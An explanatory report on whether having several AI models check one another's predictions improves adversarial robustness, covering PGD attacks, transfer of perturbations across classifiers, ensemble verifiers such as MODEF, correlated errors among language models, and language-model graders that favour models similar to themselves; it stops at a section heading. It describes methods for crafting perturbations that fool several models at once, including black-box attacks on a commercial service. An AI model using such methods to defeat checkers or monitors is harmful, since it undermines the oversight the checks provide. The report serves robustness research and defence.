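# Does having AI models check one another's predictions improve adversarial robustness, and how can the claim be tested?

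## What is claimed when models check one another

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a label, usually with a confidence score. Someone can make it return the wrong label by slightly altering the pixels in a pattern computed for that purpose, even though a person looking at the picture would notice little or no change. Such an alteration is called an adversarial perturbation, and adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep answering correctly despite it. Language models have a similar weakness to crafted text. One common proposal for reducing both weaknesses is to run several models and have them check one another.

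*Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Chow, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using a photograph of a dog from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The main classifier labelled the photograph a dog with a confidence of 0.995. After an attack altered the photograph, the classifier labelled it a horse with a confidence of 1.000. Across the images tested, the attack's largest change to any pixel averaged 0.8% of the pixel's range.

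Two more classifiers, a ResNet20 and a VGG, which are common image network designs, had learned the same task from the same collection as the first. Both still labelled the altered photograph a dog, with confidences above 0.99. A majority vote of the three therefore returns the right answer, and comparing their labels at least reveals a disagreement that may indicate tampering. The general claim is that models that check one another's outputs are harder to fool with crafted inputs than a single model.

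The choice of checking models matters a good deal. When Chow and colleagues altered the same photograph with a different attack, the main classifier, a ResNet32 and a ResNet152 all mislabelled it as a horse, so comparing their labels would not have revealed the error.

### How researchers measure an attack

An attacker who could change a picture without limit could replace the dog with a horse, so any measurement of robustness needs a perturbation budget. This budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of size. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) writes the limit as $\|dx\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $dx$ is the perturbation and $p$ selects the measure. With $p = \infty$, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel. With $p = 2$, it is the straight-line distance between the two images, and with $p = 0$, it is the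 number of pixels changed.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that a system answers correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that it still answers correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of inputs answered correctly without attack that the attack turns wrong. Robust accuracy and attack success rate have different denominators, and they can rank two systems in opposite orders, as these invented counts for 1,000 test images show:

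| System | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 950 | 570 | 95% | 57% | 40% |
| Classifier with checkers | 700 | 525 | 70% | 52.5% | 25% |

The system with checkers has the lower attack success rate but answers fewer images correctly under attack, because it had already lost 250 images before any attack. If images that a system gets wrong without an attack also count as wrong under attack, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. A designer who reports only the attack success rate can make a poor system look like an improvement. Robust accuracy also depends on how hard the tester tried, because adding a stronger attack can lower it but never raise it.

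The usual tool for finding perturbations within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It builds the perturbation in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^{t}} J(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

$x$ is the original image, $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label and $\theta$ are the model's weights. $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_{x^t} J$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the loss, and the rate at which it would rise. The sign function keeps only the direction, and the attacker moves every pixel that way by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}$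 then returns the image to the nearest point inside $B_\epsilon(x)$, the set of images within ε of the original, before the next step.

Attackers usually run PGD several times from random starting points inside the budget. Madry and colleagues found that these runs often end at solutions of similar quality, which is some reason to treat the result as close to the worst case. The iteration also matters. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that PGD is much more effective than the older fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step. Defenders also use PGD in adversarial training, which *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) describes as generating adversarial examples with PGD and then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on them.

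The formula uses a gradient, so in its basic form the attacker needs to know the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights of three classifiers can apply the same steps to the whole group by letting $J$ be the loss of their averaged output.

### What the word "checking" covers

Designers describe at least four arrangements as models checking one another. The simplest is a plain ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models by a fixed rule, without any model's output affecting what another model does. The rule may be a majority vote, which returns the most common label, or averaging, which returns the label with the highest mean confidence across the models.

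With rejection on disagreement, the system declines the input or passes it to a person if the labels differ by more than the designer allows. For the altered dog, a vote returns "dog", but a strict rejection rule returns no label because one of the three classifiers disagreed.

A separate verifier receives a proposed answer, often along with the input, and judges whether the answer is acceptable. For example, a language model may review another model's draft before the user sees it. In debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Debate's results vary a good deal between experiments.

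Many systems that designers call verification only take a vote. Each model predicts a label, the system averages or counts the predictions, and the winning label is output as "verified". Claiming that checking beats ensembling is meaningless for such a system, because the two are the same calculation. The claim is meaningful only when comparing the predictions triggers a step that a vote lacks, such as a refusal, a critique or a revision. Cross-verification in the strict sense includes such a step, and any advantage it has over ensembling comes from that step alone.

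### What the attacker can reach and what the attacker knows

In a shared-input attack, every model in the group receives the same perturbed input, as when any number of classifiers receive the same doctored camera image. In a partial attack, the attacker controls only some of the models or some of their sources of information. For example, a sticker that misleads a vehicle's camera may not affect its radar, and a planted document may reach only one agent in a team. A checker may still have clean information in a partial attack, but not in a shared-input attack, so success against partial attacks is weak evidence about shared-input attacks.

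Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack ignores the defence under test. Typically, the attacker computes perturbations against one undefended model and then submits them to the group. An adaptive attack targets the complete defence, using knowledge of how it works. An attacker who lacks the models' weights and can only submit inputs and observe outputs may still adapt by searching for inputs that fool the group as a whole. The distinction has mattered in practice because adaptive attacks have broken ensemble defences that looked strong under static ones.

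### The "verification ensemble" of 2019

Chow and colleagues made the claim early and clearly for the verification ensemble in their system, MODEF. They reasoned that two models trained on the same data can reach similar accuracy with quite different decision boundaries, so a perturbation computed against one may have no effect on the other. They argued that if the defender selects models that fail independently, adversarial examples are "unlikely to be transferable to all of the member models".

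MODEF has two layers. The first cleans the image with denoising autoencoders, which are networks trained to restore pictures from noisy copies. The second hands the cleaned image to a team of verifiers, drawn from a pool of ten ready-made models whose clean accuracy is close to that of the target, the model under protection. To choose a team, Chow and colleagues computed a kappa coefficient for each pair of models, a measure of agreement that approaches 1 as the two agree more, and kept teams of three or more with a low average kappa. The team's answer is

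$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{j} \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i=1}^{Z} V_{i,j}(x)$$

where $Z$ is the number of verifiers and $V_{i,j}(x)$ is the confidence that verifier $i$ gives to label $j$. This is an averaging ensemble. The target's own answer does not appear in the formula, and in the experiments the verification layer alone never flagged an image as suspicious.

Chow and colleagues attacked 100 images from each of two collections, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, in ten or eleven ways. The target had classified all of these images correctly before the attacks. Without protection, it classified an average of 12% of the attacked MNIST images correctly. The verification ensemble averaged 89% on both collections, and the two layers together averaged 94%. Adversarial training, under largely the same attacks, averaged 81% on MNIST and 61% on CIFAR-10. The verification ensemble's lowest score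 was 54%, against a CIFAR-10 attack that heavily alters about a tenth of the pixels.

These percentages are defence success rates, which count both correctly labelled and flagged images as successes. The rate can therefore rise while correct answers fall, as happened with the denoising layer. On MNIST, with a single denoiser trained on Gaussian noise, the target correctly labelled 73% of attacked images. When Chow and colleagues added a second, weaker denoiser and flagged every image on which the two led to different labels, correct answers fell to 28% and flags rose to 58%, which raised the defence success rate from 73% to 86%. Whether that is an improvement depends entirely on how much trouble a flag causes the user.

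The more awkward result for the claim is that one member of the MNIST team did almost as well alone as the whole team. The team, which averaged 89%, consisted of a small neural network, a MobileNet and a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier. The support vector machine alone averaged 88%. Over the ten attacks, the team gave 886 correct answers out of 1,000 and the support vector machine gave 879, and on four of the attacks the support vector machine did better. Two other teams, neither of which included the support vector machine, averaged 70% and 76%. Most of the protection on MNIST therefore seems to have come from including one model very unlike the target, and little from combining it with others. The choice of team may also make the method look better than it is. Chow and colleagues picked it as the most accurate on their low-kappa list, but its clean accuracy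 was below that of a low-kappa team they drew at random, so they presumably chose it for its accuracy under attack.

Nobody attacked the support vector machine directly, so the 88% figure doesn't show that it is hard to fool. Chow and colleagues studied only black-box attacks, in which the adversary has access only to the target's prediction interface, and they computed every perturbation against the target alone. The attacks could therefore fool the verifiers only by transferring from the target. In the terms above, the attacks were shared-input and static. Chow and colleagues left PGD out of the published results for lack of space.

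The same group extended the design to ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, in *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2019). They described the output layer as verifying and repairing the target's prediction with "multiple failure-independent model verifiers". Their candidates were VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, though VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in their number of layers. They preferred repair to rejection because a defence that can only raise an alarm may not suit a self-driving car or a diagnostic system, which cannot tolerate the interruption.

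### Official and commercial statements

The claim has since appeared in guidance for practitioners. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by an American non-profit research organisation, lists "Predictive AI Ensembles" among its defences. In the wording of 31 July 2026, MITRE advises developers to use diverse models to reduce reliance on any one of them and improve robustness against adversarial examples. Diversity may come from different architectures, training procedures, features or model families. Developers should then combine the predictions by "an aggregation or adjudication method" that prevents an example that evades one model from controlling the system's output. Aggregation includes voting, and adjudication could include a much wider range of methods.

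MITRE treats independent physical sensors, which address partial attacks, in a separate entry from ensembles, and it places language models that review or judge other models' outputs under guardrails for generative AI. Its entry on cleaning up inputs before a model receives them advises testing against adaptive attackers. The ensemble entry does not, although ensembles seem to need such testing just as much.

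*Ensemble Methods*, a documentation page from the AI security company Mindgard, comes closest to the popular form of the claim. It recommends using several models together so that predictions are "verified through consensus", because an attack that evades one model family may fail against another. Consensus here means only that the models' outputs agree.

European law is more guarded. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, high-risk AI systems may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". This provision is in a paragraph about errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The next paragraph covers adversarial examples and calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks, but does not mention redundancy. A backup protects against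 chance failures, and the Act does not treat attacks as failures of that kind. These provisions do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I.

Businesses are already using AI models to check one another, without waiting for the evidence. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reported in November on research by the firm GWI, which found UK business leaders using one AI to fact-check another. Of the leaders surveyed, 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. These leaders are concerned with ordinary error, and a second model may well catch some of that but still give no protection against a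 person who designs an input to fool both models.

### The argument in four premises

All these statements rest on one argument, which needs four premises. The first three support the conclusion that the group is more robust than a single model, and the fourth is needed to attribute the improvement to the checking.

1. *The models fail on different inputs.* Chow and colleagues give the arithmetic. Five classifiers that are each right 70% of the time, with completely independent errors, reach 83.7% under a majority vote, and 101 of them reach 99.9%. If all the classifiers fail on the same inputs, the vote stays at 70% however many there are. Low agreement between pairs of models on test images is indirect evidence of independence under attack, because an attacker does not draw inputs at random.

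2. *An attacker cannot cheaply fool enough of them together.* Models may make unrelated mistakes on natural pictures and still share a perturbation, somewhere within the budget, that defeats them all. How many count as "enough" depends on the rule. To control a majority vote of three, the attacker needs two models to give the same wrong label; where the system rejects any disagreement, the attacker needs all three. "Cheaply" refers to the size of the perturbation, or to the computation and the queries it takes to find one.

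3. *Disagreement can be turned into a correct or safe output.* Two different labels for one image prove that at least one model is wrong, without identifying which. The system then needs either a reliable way to find the right answer or a refusal that does little harm. An attacker whose aim is disruption may be content to cause refusals.

4. *The measured gain comes from the checking.* A group of models differs from a single model in several ways at once. It usually takes a vote, uses more computation and may have seen more varied training data, and it may contain one member that the attack happens not to affect. Any of these can raise the score with no help from a comparison of outputs, as the support vector machine in MODEF very nearly did by itself.

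## Whether different models fail on the same inputs

Take three models that vote, each of which answers 20% of inputs wrongly. Suppose that models in error give the same wrong label, so that two failures decide the vote. If the failures are independent, the vote goes wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

Suppose three models each fail on 20% of inputs and the majority vote decides the answer. If their failures are independent, the vote is wrong on 10.4% of inputs, about half the error rate of one model. If the three always fail together, the vote is wrong on 20% of inputs, the same as one model. If failures always occur in exactly two of the three models, the vote is wrong on 30% of inputs, which is worse than using one model.

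An attacker changes the calculation. Suppose the attacker computes a perturbation that fools one model for certain, and that it transfers to each of the other two with probability $t$, independently. The attacker needs only one of those two to win the vote, so the attack succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-t)^2$$

The vote fails 36% of the time when $t$ is 0.2 and 84% of the time when $t$ is 0.6. A single model would fail every time, so the vote helps in both cases, but much less when transfer is common. With five models, the failure rate drops from 36% to 18% when $t$ is 0.2, but only from 84% to 82% when $t$ is 0.6.

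Transfers to the two remaining models may not be independent. If every perturbation that fools one of them also fools the other, the attacker wins the vote with probability $t$, which is lower than if the transfers were independent. But if the system answers only when all three models agree, the attack succeeds with probability $t^2$ when the transfers are independent and with the higher probability $t$ when they always occur together.

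### Ordinary failures and chosen failures

Designers usually estimate independence from test images, as Chow and colleagues did with the kappa coefficient. For two classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$, the quantity behind such estimates is the chance that both fail on an image $x$ with correct label $y$:

$$\Pr_x\left[f_1(x)\neq y \text{ and } f_2(x)\neq y\right]$$

Under attack, what counts is the chance that some perturbation $\delta$ within the budget makes both fail:

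$$\Pr_x\left[\exists\,\delta,\ \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon:\ f_1(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ and } f_2(x+\delta)\neq y\right]$$

The expression for ordinary errors averages over inputs that nobody chose, while the expression for attacks counts a failure if any allowed point near an image fools both models. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 50 of 1,000 test images, with no image in common. Their joint failure rate on the test images is zero, which is lower than it would be if their errors were independent. Yet each of the 1,000 images could have an altered version within the attack budget that fools both classifiers, and results on the unaltered images would not reveal this.

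Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, describe this as a matter of overlapping sets. Around each image, every model has a set of altered images that it gets wrong, and the group is vulnerable where those sets overlap. They propose a measure of the overlap for a group $\mathcal{E}$:

$$\mathrm{CR}(\mathcal{E}) = \frac{A(\mathcal{E})}{\prod_{f \in \mathcal{E}} A(f)}$$

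$A(f)$ is the share of attacked images that model $f$ gets wrong, and $A(\mathcal{E})$ is the share on which all the models give the same wrong label. If an attack fools each of three models on half the images and the models fail independently, it should fool all three on 12.5% of images. If all three give the same wrong label on 40% of images, the ratio of the observed share to the predicted one is 3.2. A low ratio against one attack is weak evidence that the ratio will be low against another.

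Ordinary errors are still worth examining. If separately built systems make the same mistakes when no attacker is present, they probably rely on the same cues, which an attacker can exploit.

### Programs written independently

The best-known test of independent failure comes from software engineering. Engineers had hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

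Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, which were different for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

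Six of the programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in a thousand. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

The common faults turned up at both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom does not explain the pattern. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The programmers gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Knight and Leveson suggested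 that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes on the same parts.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages produced 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. More than one program failed on 429 of a million random inputs, against 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and across several companies' models.

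Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and found an average of 131 failures per group, compared with 387 for a single program. But one bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures in the experiment. Without it, the average for single programs falls to about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. Voting did not prevent the worst groups of three from failing on 419 inputs. An attacker who knew of the circle mistake would only need to try inputs that trigger it.

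### Mistakes that language models share

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of text, so they probably share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured these shared errors on two public leaderboards. One has the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other, Helm, has the answers of 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

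On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42% against 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to people and models alike. The reason for the agreement makes little difference to a vote, however, because two models that choose the same wrong option outvote one that does not.

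Using models from different companies reduces shared mistakes only a little. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for other differences, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and about 7 on the larger leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more than company on Helm, where an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement on wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

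Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same result with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues corrected for that:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, computed from the probabilities the two models assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. A score of 0 means the two models agree no more than independent models would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose with capability on both question collections, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

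A model acting as a verifier is least useful on the errors it shares with the model it checks. Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for the graded models' actual accuracy. Kim and colleagues observed that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself.

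How many independent opinions is a group of such models worth? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, answered this for nine models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli recorded each model's errors, took the average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ between the errors of two models, and applied a standard formula from survey statistics:

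$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

With $k = 9$ models and an average correlation of $\bar{\phi} = 0.391$, the group is equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. This number approaches $1/\bar{\phi}$ as $k$ grows, so adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the models kept their individual error patterns but voted independently. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent.

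Two details qualify this result. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and drew a third of the items from those on which the annotators disagreed most, so some of the answers counted as shared errors are reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. The vote barely beat the best single model, which scored 71.8%, but it beat the average member, which scored about 67.5%, by a wider margin, so a designer who does not know in advance which model is best gains something from the vote. On two similar collections of items, however, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

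Two other recent papers also found that different models tend to make the same errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on models that made rough numerical estimates. Errors of different models correlated at 0.59, and at that correlation 30 answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Repeated answers from a single model correlated at 0.91, so mixing models added some variety, but not much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

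More voters cannot repair this. *Odds Law* (2026) sets out the limit for a very large committee. Let $S$ stand for everything the voters have in common on a given input, and $p(S)$ for the chance that a voter is right given $S$. As the committee grows, its error rate approaches

$$\Pr\left[p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right]$$

which is the share of inputs on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which fits a model of this kind to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, likewise finds that shared errors leave some error however large the committee. For ordinary inputs the remainder may be small and tolerable. An attacker, though, works to move an input into precisely that region.

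### How often perturbations transfer

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured how well attacks transfer between five classifiers trained on ImageNet: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They selected 100 images that all five classified correctly, altered them to fool one classifier, and tested the altered images on the other four. They began with untargeted attacks, in which the attacker accepts any wrong label.

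Perturbations made for one classifier fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Those made for ResNet-152 alone fooled VGG-16 on 81% of the images and GoogLeNet on 89%. If the two transfers were independent, at least one of these two models would fail on 98% of the images, and the correct label would lose its majority in a vote of all three.

Differences in architecture did not reliably protect models. Perturbations made for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 on 83% of images, compared with 82% for those made for ResNet-152 and 79% for those made for ResNet-101, both close relatives of ResNet-50. This is some evidence against the advice from MITRE and Mindgard to combine different model families, at least when the families were trained on the same images.

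The perturbations were large, however. The typical change to a pixel value was about 23 on a scale from 0 to 255, or 9% of the range, and a person could probably have noticed it. When Liu and colleagues kept the typical change below 2, the perturbations still fooled the classifier they were made for but did not transfer well. Size alone does not explain the transfer, because random noise fooled the classifiers far less. But a transfer rate means little without the perturbation budget used to measure it, because a group of models may offer protection at a small budget but not at a larger one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report of a public contest between attackers and defenders of image classifiers, gives transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models, the data and other factors.

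Game-playing systems can also share weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, despite playing badly by ordinary standards. Its main trick is to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. With no further training, the same opponent also won games against other superhuman Go programs, though far less often. Human experts could learn the trick and use it to beat such programs consistently. The attack is a whole strategy and has no perturbation budget, so its success rates are weak evidence about images. But the programs had learned the game separately and still shared a weakness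 that ordinary play between strong opponents had not exposed.

### Why perturbations transfer

One explanation is that models trained on the same data learn to use the same fragile patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to match the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation allowed:

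$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Some features meet the left condition but not the right one. They help classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse them with a change too small for a person to notice. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using these features because it doesn't distinguish patterns people can see from those they can't.

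This idea is based on an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They took an image, say of a dog, picked another label at random, say "cat", and perturbed the image slightly until a standard classifier called it a cat. They stored the result with the label "cat" and repeated the process to build a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. A new classifier trained only on this set classified ordinary images with good accuracy. Only the perturbations connected the training images with their labels, so they must contain patterns that indicate cats in ordinary photographs. If so, any two classifiers that learn from such photographs are likely to use those patterns, and a perturbation that reverses them will affect both.

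This explanation is incomplete, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, because one can construct adversarial perturbations that use no such patterns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also found that the fragile patterns were of little use to models trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They concluded that the patterns are shortcuts specific to a way of training. This suggests that checkers trained by quite different methods may share fewer weaknesses than checkers that differ only in architecture, although the different training would not make any individual checker robust.

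Liu and colleagues found that perturbations transferred between their ImageNet classifiers even though the classifiers' gradients were almost at right angles to one another. This contradicts another explanation for transfer, that the models' gradients point the same way, so a step that raises one model's loss also raises the others'. Earlier work on small images had made that explanation look plausible.

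Some geometry removes the puzzle. For two models with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ scaled to length 1, Adam and Speciel calculate the share of all directions in which a small step lowers both models' confidence in the correct label:

$$R = \frac{\pi - \arccos(g_1 \cdot g_2)}{2\pi}$$

The share of directions that lower both models' confidence is one half if their gradients are identical, one quarter if they are at right angles, and zero only if they are exactly opposed. For three models with gradients at right angles, the share that lowers all three confidences is one eighth, and an attacker can deliberately choose a direction within that eighth. Stepping against the sum of the three gradients lowers each model's confidence by $1/\sqrt{3}$ as much as a step of the same length aimed at that model alone. To match the effect of those single-model attacks, the attacker needs a perturbation about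 1.7 times as large for all three models, or 1.4 times as large for two of them. This calculation treats the models as linear near the image, which is only roughly true, but it suggests that gradients at right angles make joint failure only modestly harder to cause.

Right-angled gradients also describe only the starting point, while an attack travels some distance from it. Liu and colleagues plotted the labels that five classifiers gave around one photograph of an anemone fish, on a plane through image space containing VGG-16's gradient direction and one random direction. The regions in which the classifiers labelled the image correctly had closely matching boundaries, and all five were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. A step large enough to leave one region was therefore likely to leave the others. One photograph is weak evidence, but the result is consistent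 with the transfer rates.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why separately trained networks should have overlapping weak directions. Networks commonly represent more concepts than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The directions that stand for different concepts then cannot all be at right angles, so a change along one concept's direction also affects other concepts. An attacker can exploit these side effects, and if two networks arrange their concepts in the same way, the same perturbation works on both.

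To test this, Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks that had to represent more classes than they had dimensions. They varied how strongly the parts of the input occurred together, and compared networks that started from different random values. When the parts were unrelated, the networks arranged the classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the parts occurred together in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern linked all the parts, the networks arranged the classes almost identically and 98% transferred.

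The transfer rates come from these artificial networks. For vision transformers, a current type of image model, Stevinson and colleagues instead report how the networks arrange classes. Networks trained on the same images from different random starting values had very similar arrangements, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. Training the same network several times therefore probably produces models that differ little in which inputs they fail on. Models deliberately trained to have different weaknesses are a separate case, with their own results under attack.

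### Perturbations made for several models

An attacker who wants a perturbation to transfer can compute it against several models at once. Liu and colleagues did this by attacking the average prediction of four classifiers. To push an image $x$ towards a chosen wrong label $y^*$, the attacker looks for an altered image $x^*$ that minimises

$$-\log\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, p_i(y^* \mid x^*)\right) + \lambda\, d(x, x^*)$$

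Here $p_i(y^* \mid x^*)$ is the probability that classifier $i$ gives to the chosen label, the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the size of the change, $d$, counts against it. Liu and colleagues then tried the result on the fifth classifier, which had played no part in the calculation. They repeated the procedure with each of the five as the one left out:

| Perturbation made for | Attacker's aim | Typical change per pixel value (of 255) | Success on a classifier not used to make it |
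|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | Any wrong label | 23 | 61–95% |
| Four classifiers | Any wrong label | 17 | 94–100% |
| One classifier | A chosen label | 23 | 0–4% |
| Four classifiers | A chosen label | 30 | 11–46% |

When the attacker would accept any wrong label, attacks built on four source models transferred almost perfectly, with smaller image changes than attacks built on one model needed. A plausible reason is that each classifier has some weaknesses of its own. In the slice of image space around the anemone fish, VGG-16 had a small misclassified area inside the region it otherwise labelled correctly, and the other classifiers did not. An attack on VGG-16 alone can end in such an area and fool no other model. An attack on four classifiers gains little from a weakness that only one of them has, so it tends to find weaknesses that all four share, and a fifth model trained on similar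 data is likely to share them too.

An attacker can do this without access to the defender's models. Liu and colleagues sent altered images to Clarifai, a commercial classification service, without knowing its models, training data or list of labels. When they used only VGG-16 to perturb images towards a chosen label, Clarifai gave 57% of them labels irrelevant to their true content. With four source models, the figure was 76%.

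The transfer rate $t$ is therefore partly under the attacker's control. A designer who measures $t$ with perturbations made for one model, as Chow and colleagues did for MODEF, has tested only a weak attack. The lowest rate in the table for four sources and any wrong label is 94%. At that rate, a majority of three unseen classifiers would fail on about 99% of images if the transfers were independent.

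### Where the models still differ

The evidence is more favourable to the premise when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. In Liu and colleagues' tests, single-source perturbations made another classifier give the chosen label at most 4% of the time, and larger perturbations did not help. An attacker who controlled one of three voters in this way would win the vote for the chosen label on at most 8% of images. With four-source perturbations, the rates in the table would give the attacker the chosen majority label from three unseen classifiers on only 3% to 44% of images, again assuming independent transfers. Clarifai returned labels close to the attacker's choice for only 18% of the four-source images and 2% of the images made for VGG-16 alone.

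Untargeted attacks may also make the models disagree. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), from the group that built MODEF, argue in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* that different classifiers often give different wrong labels to the same altered image, and that attacks transfer even less well between different kinds of learning algorithm. The support vector machine in MODEF performed well, which is consistent with this. But the pattern is not reliable, because earlier researchers had found perturbations that transferred between fundamentally different kinds of classifier on MNIST.

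If two of three models give different wrong labels, no label has a majority. The attacker has then prevented a correct answer but cannot force a false one, and the disagreement is visible. Adam and Speciel therefore consider transferable perturbations dangerous mainly when they cause different models to give the same wrong label. However, they add that attacking several models together makes this considerably more common.

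Cross-checking is less promising for language models that answer multiple-choice questions, because they often choose the same wrong option even without an attacker. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Two checkers that return only "safe" or "unsafe" always agree when they fail on the same input, because there is only one wrong answer.

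## Attacks designed against the whole group of models

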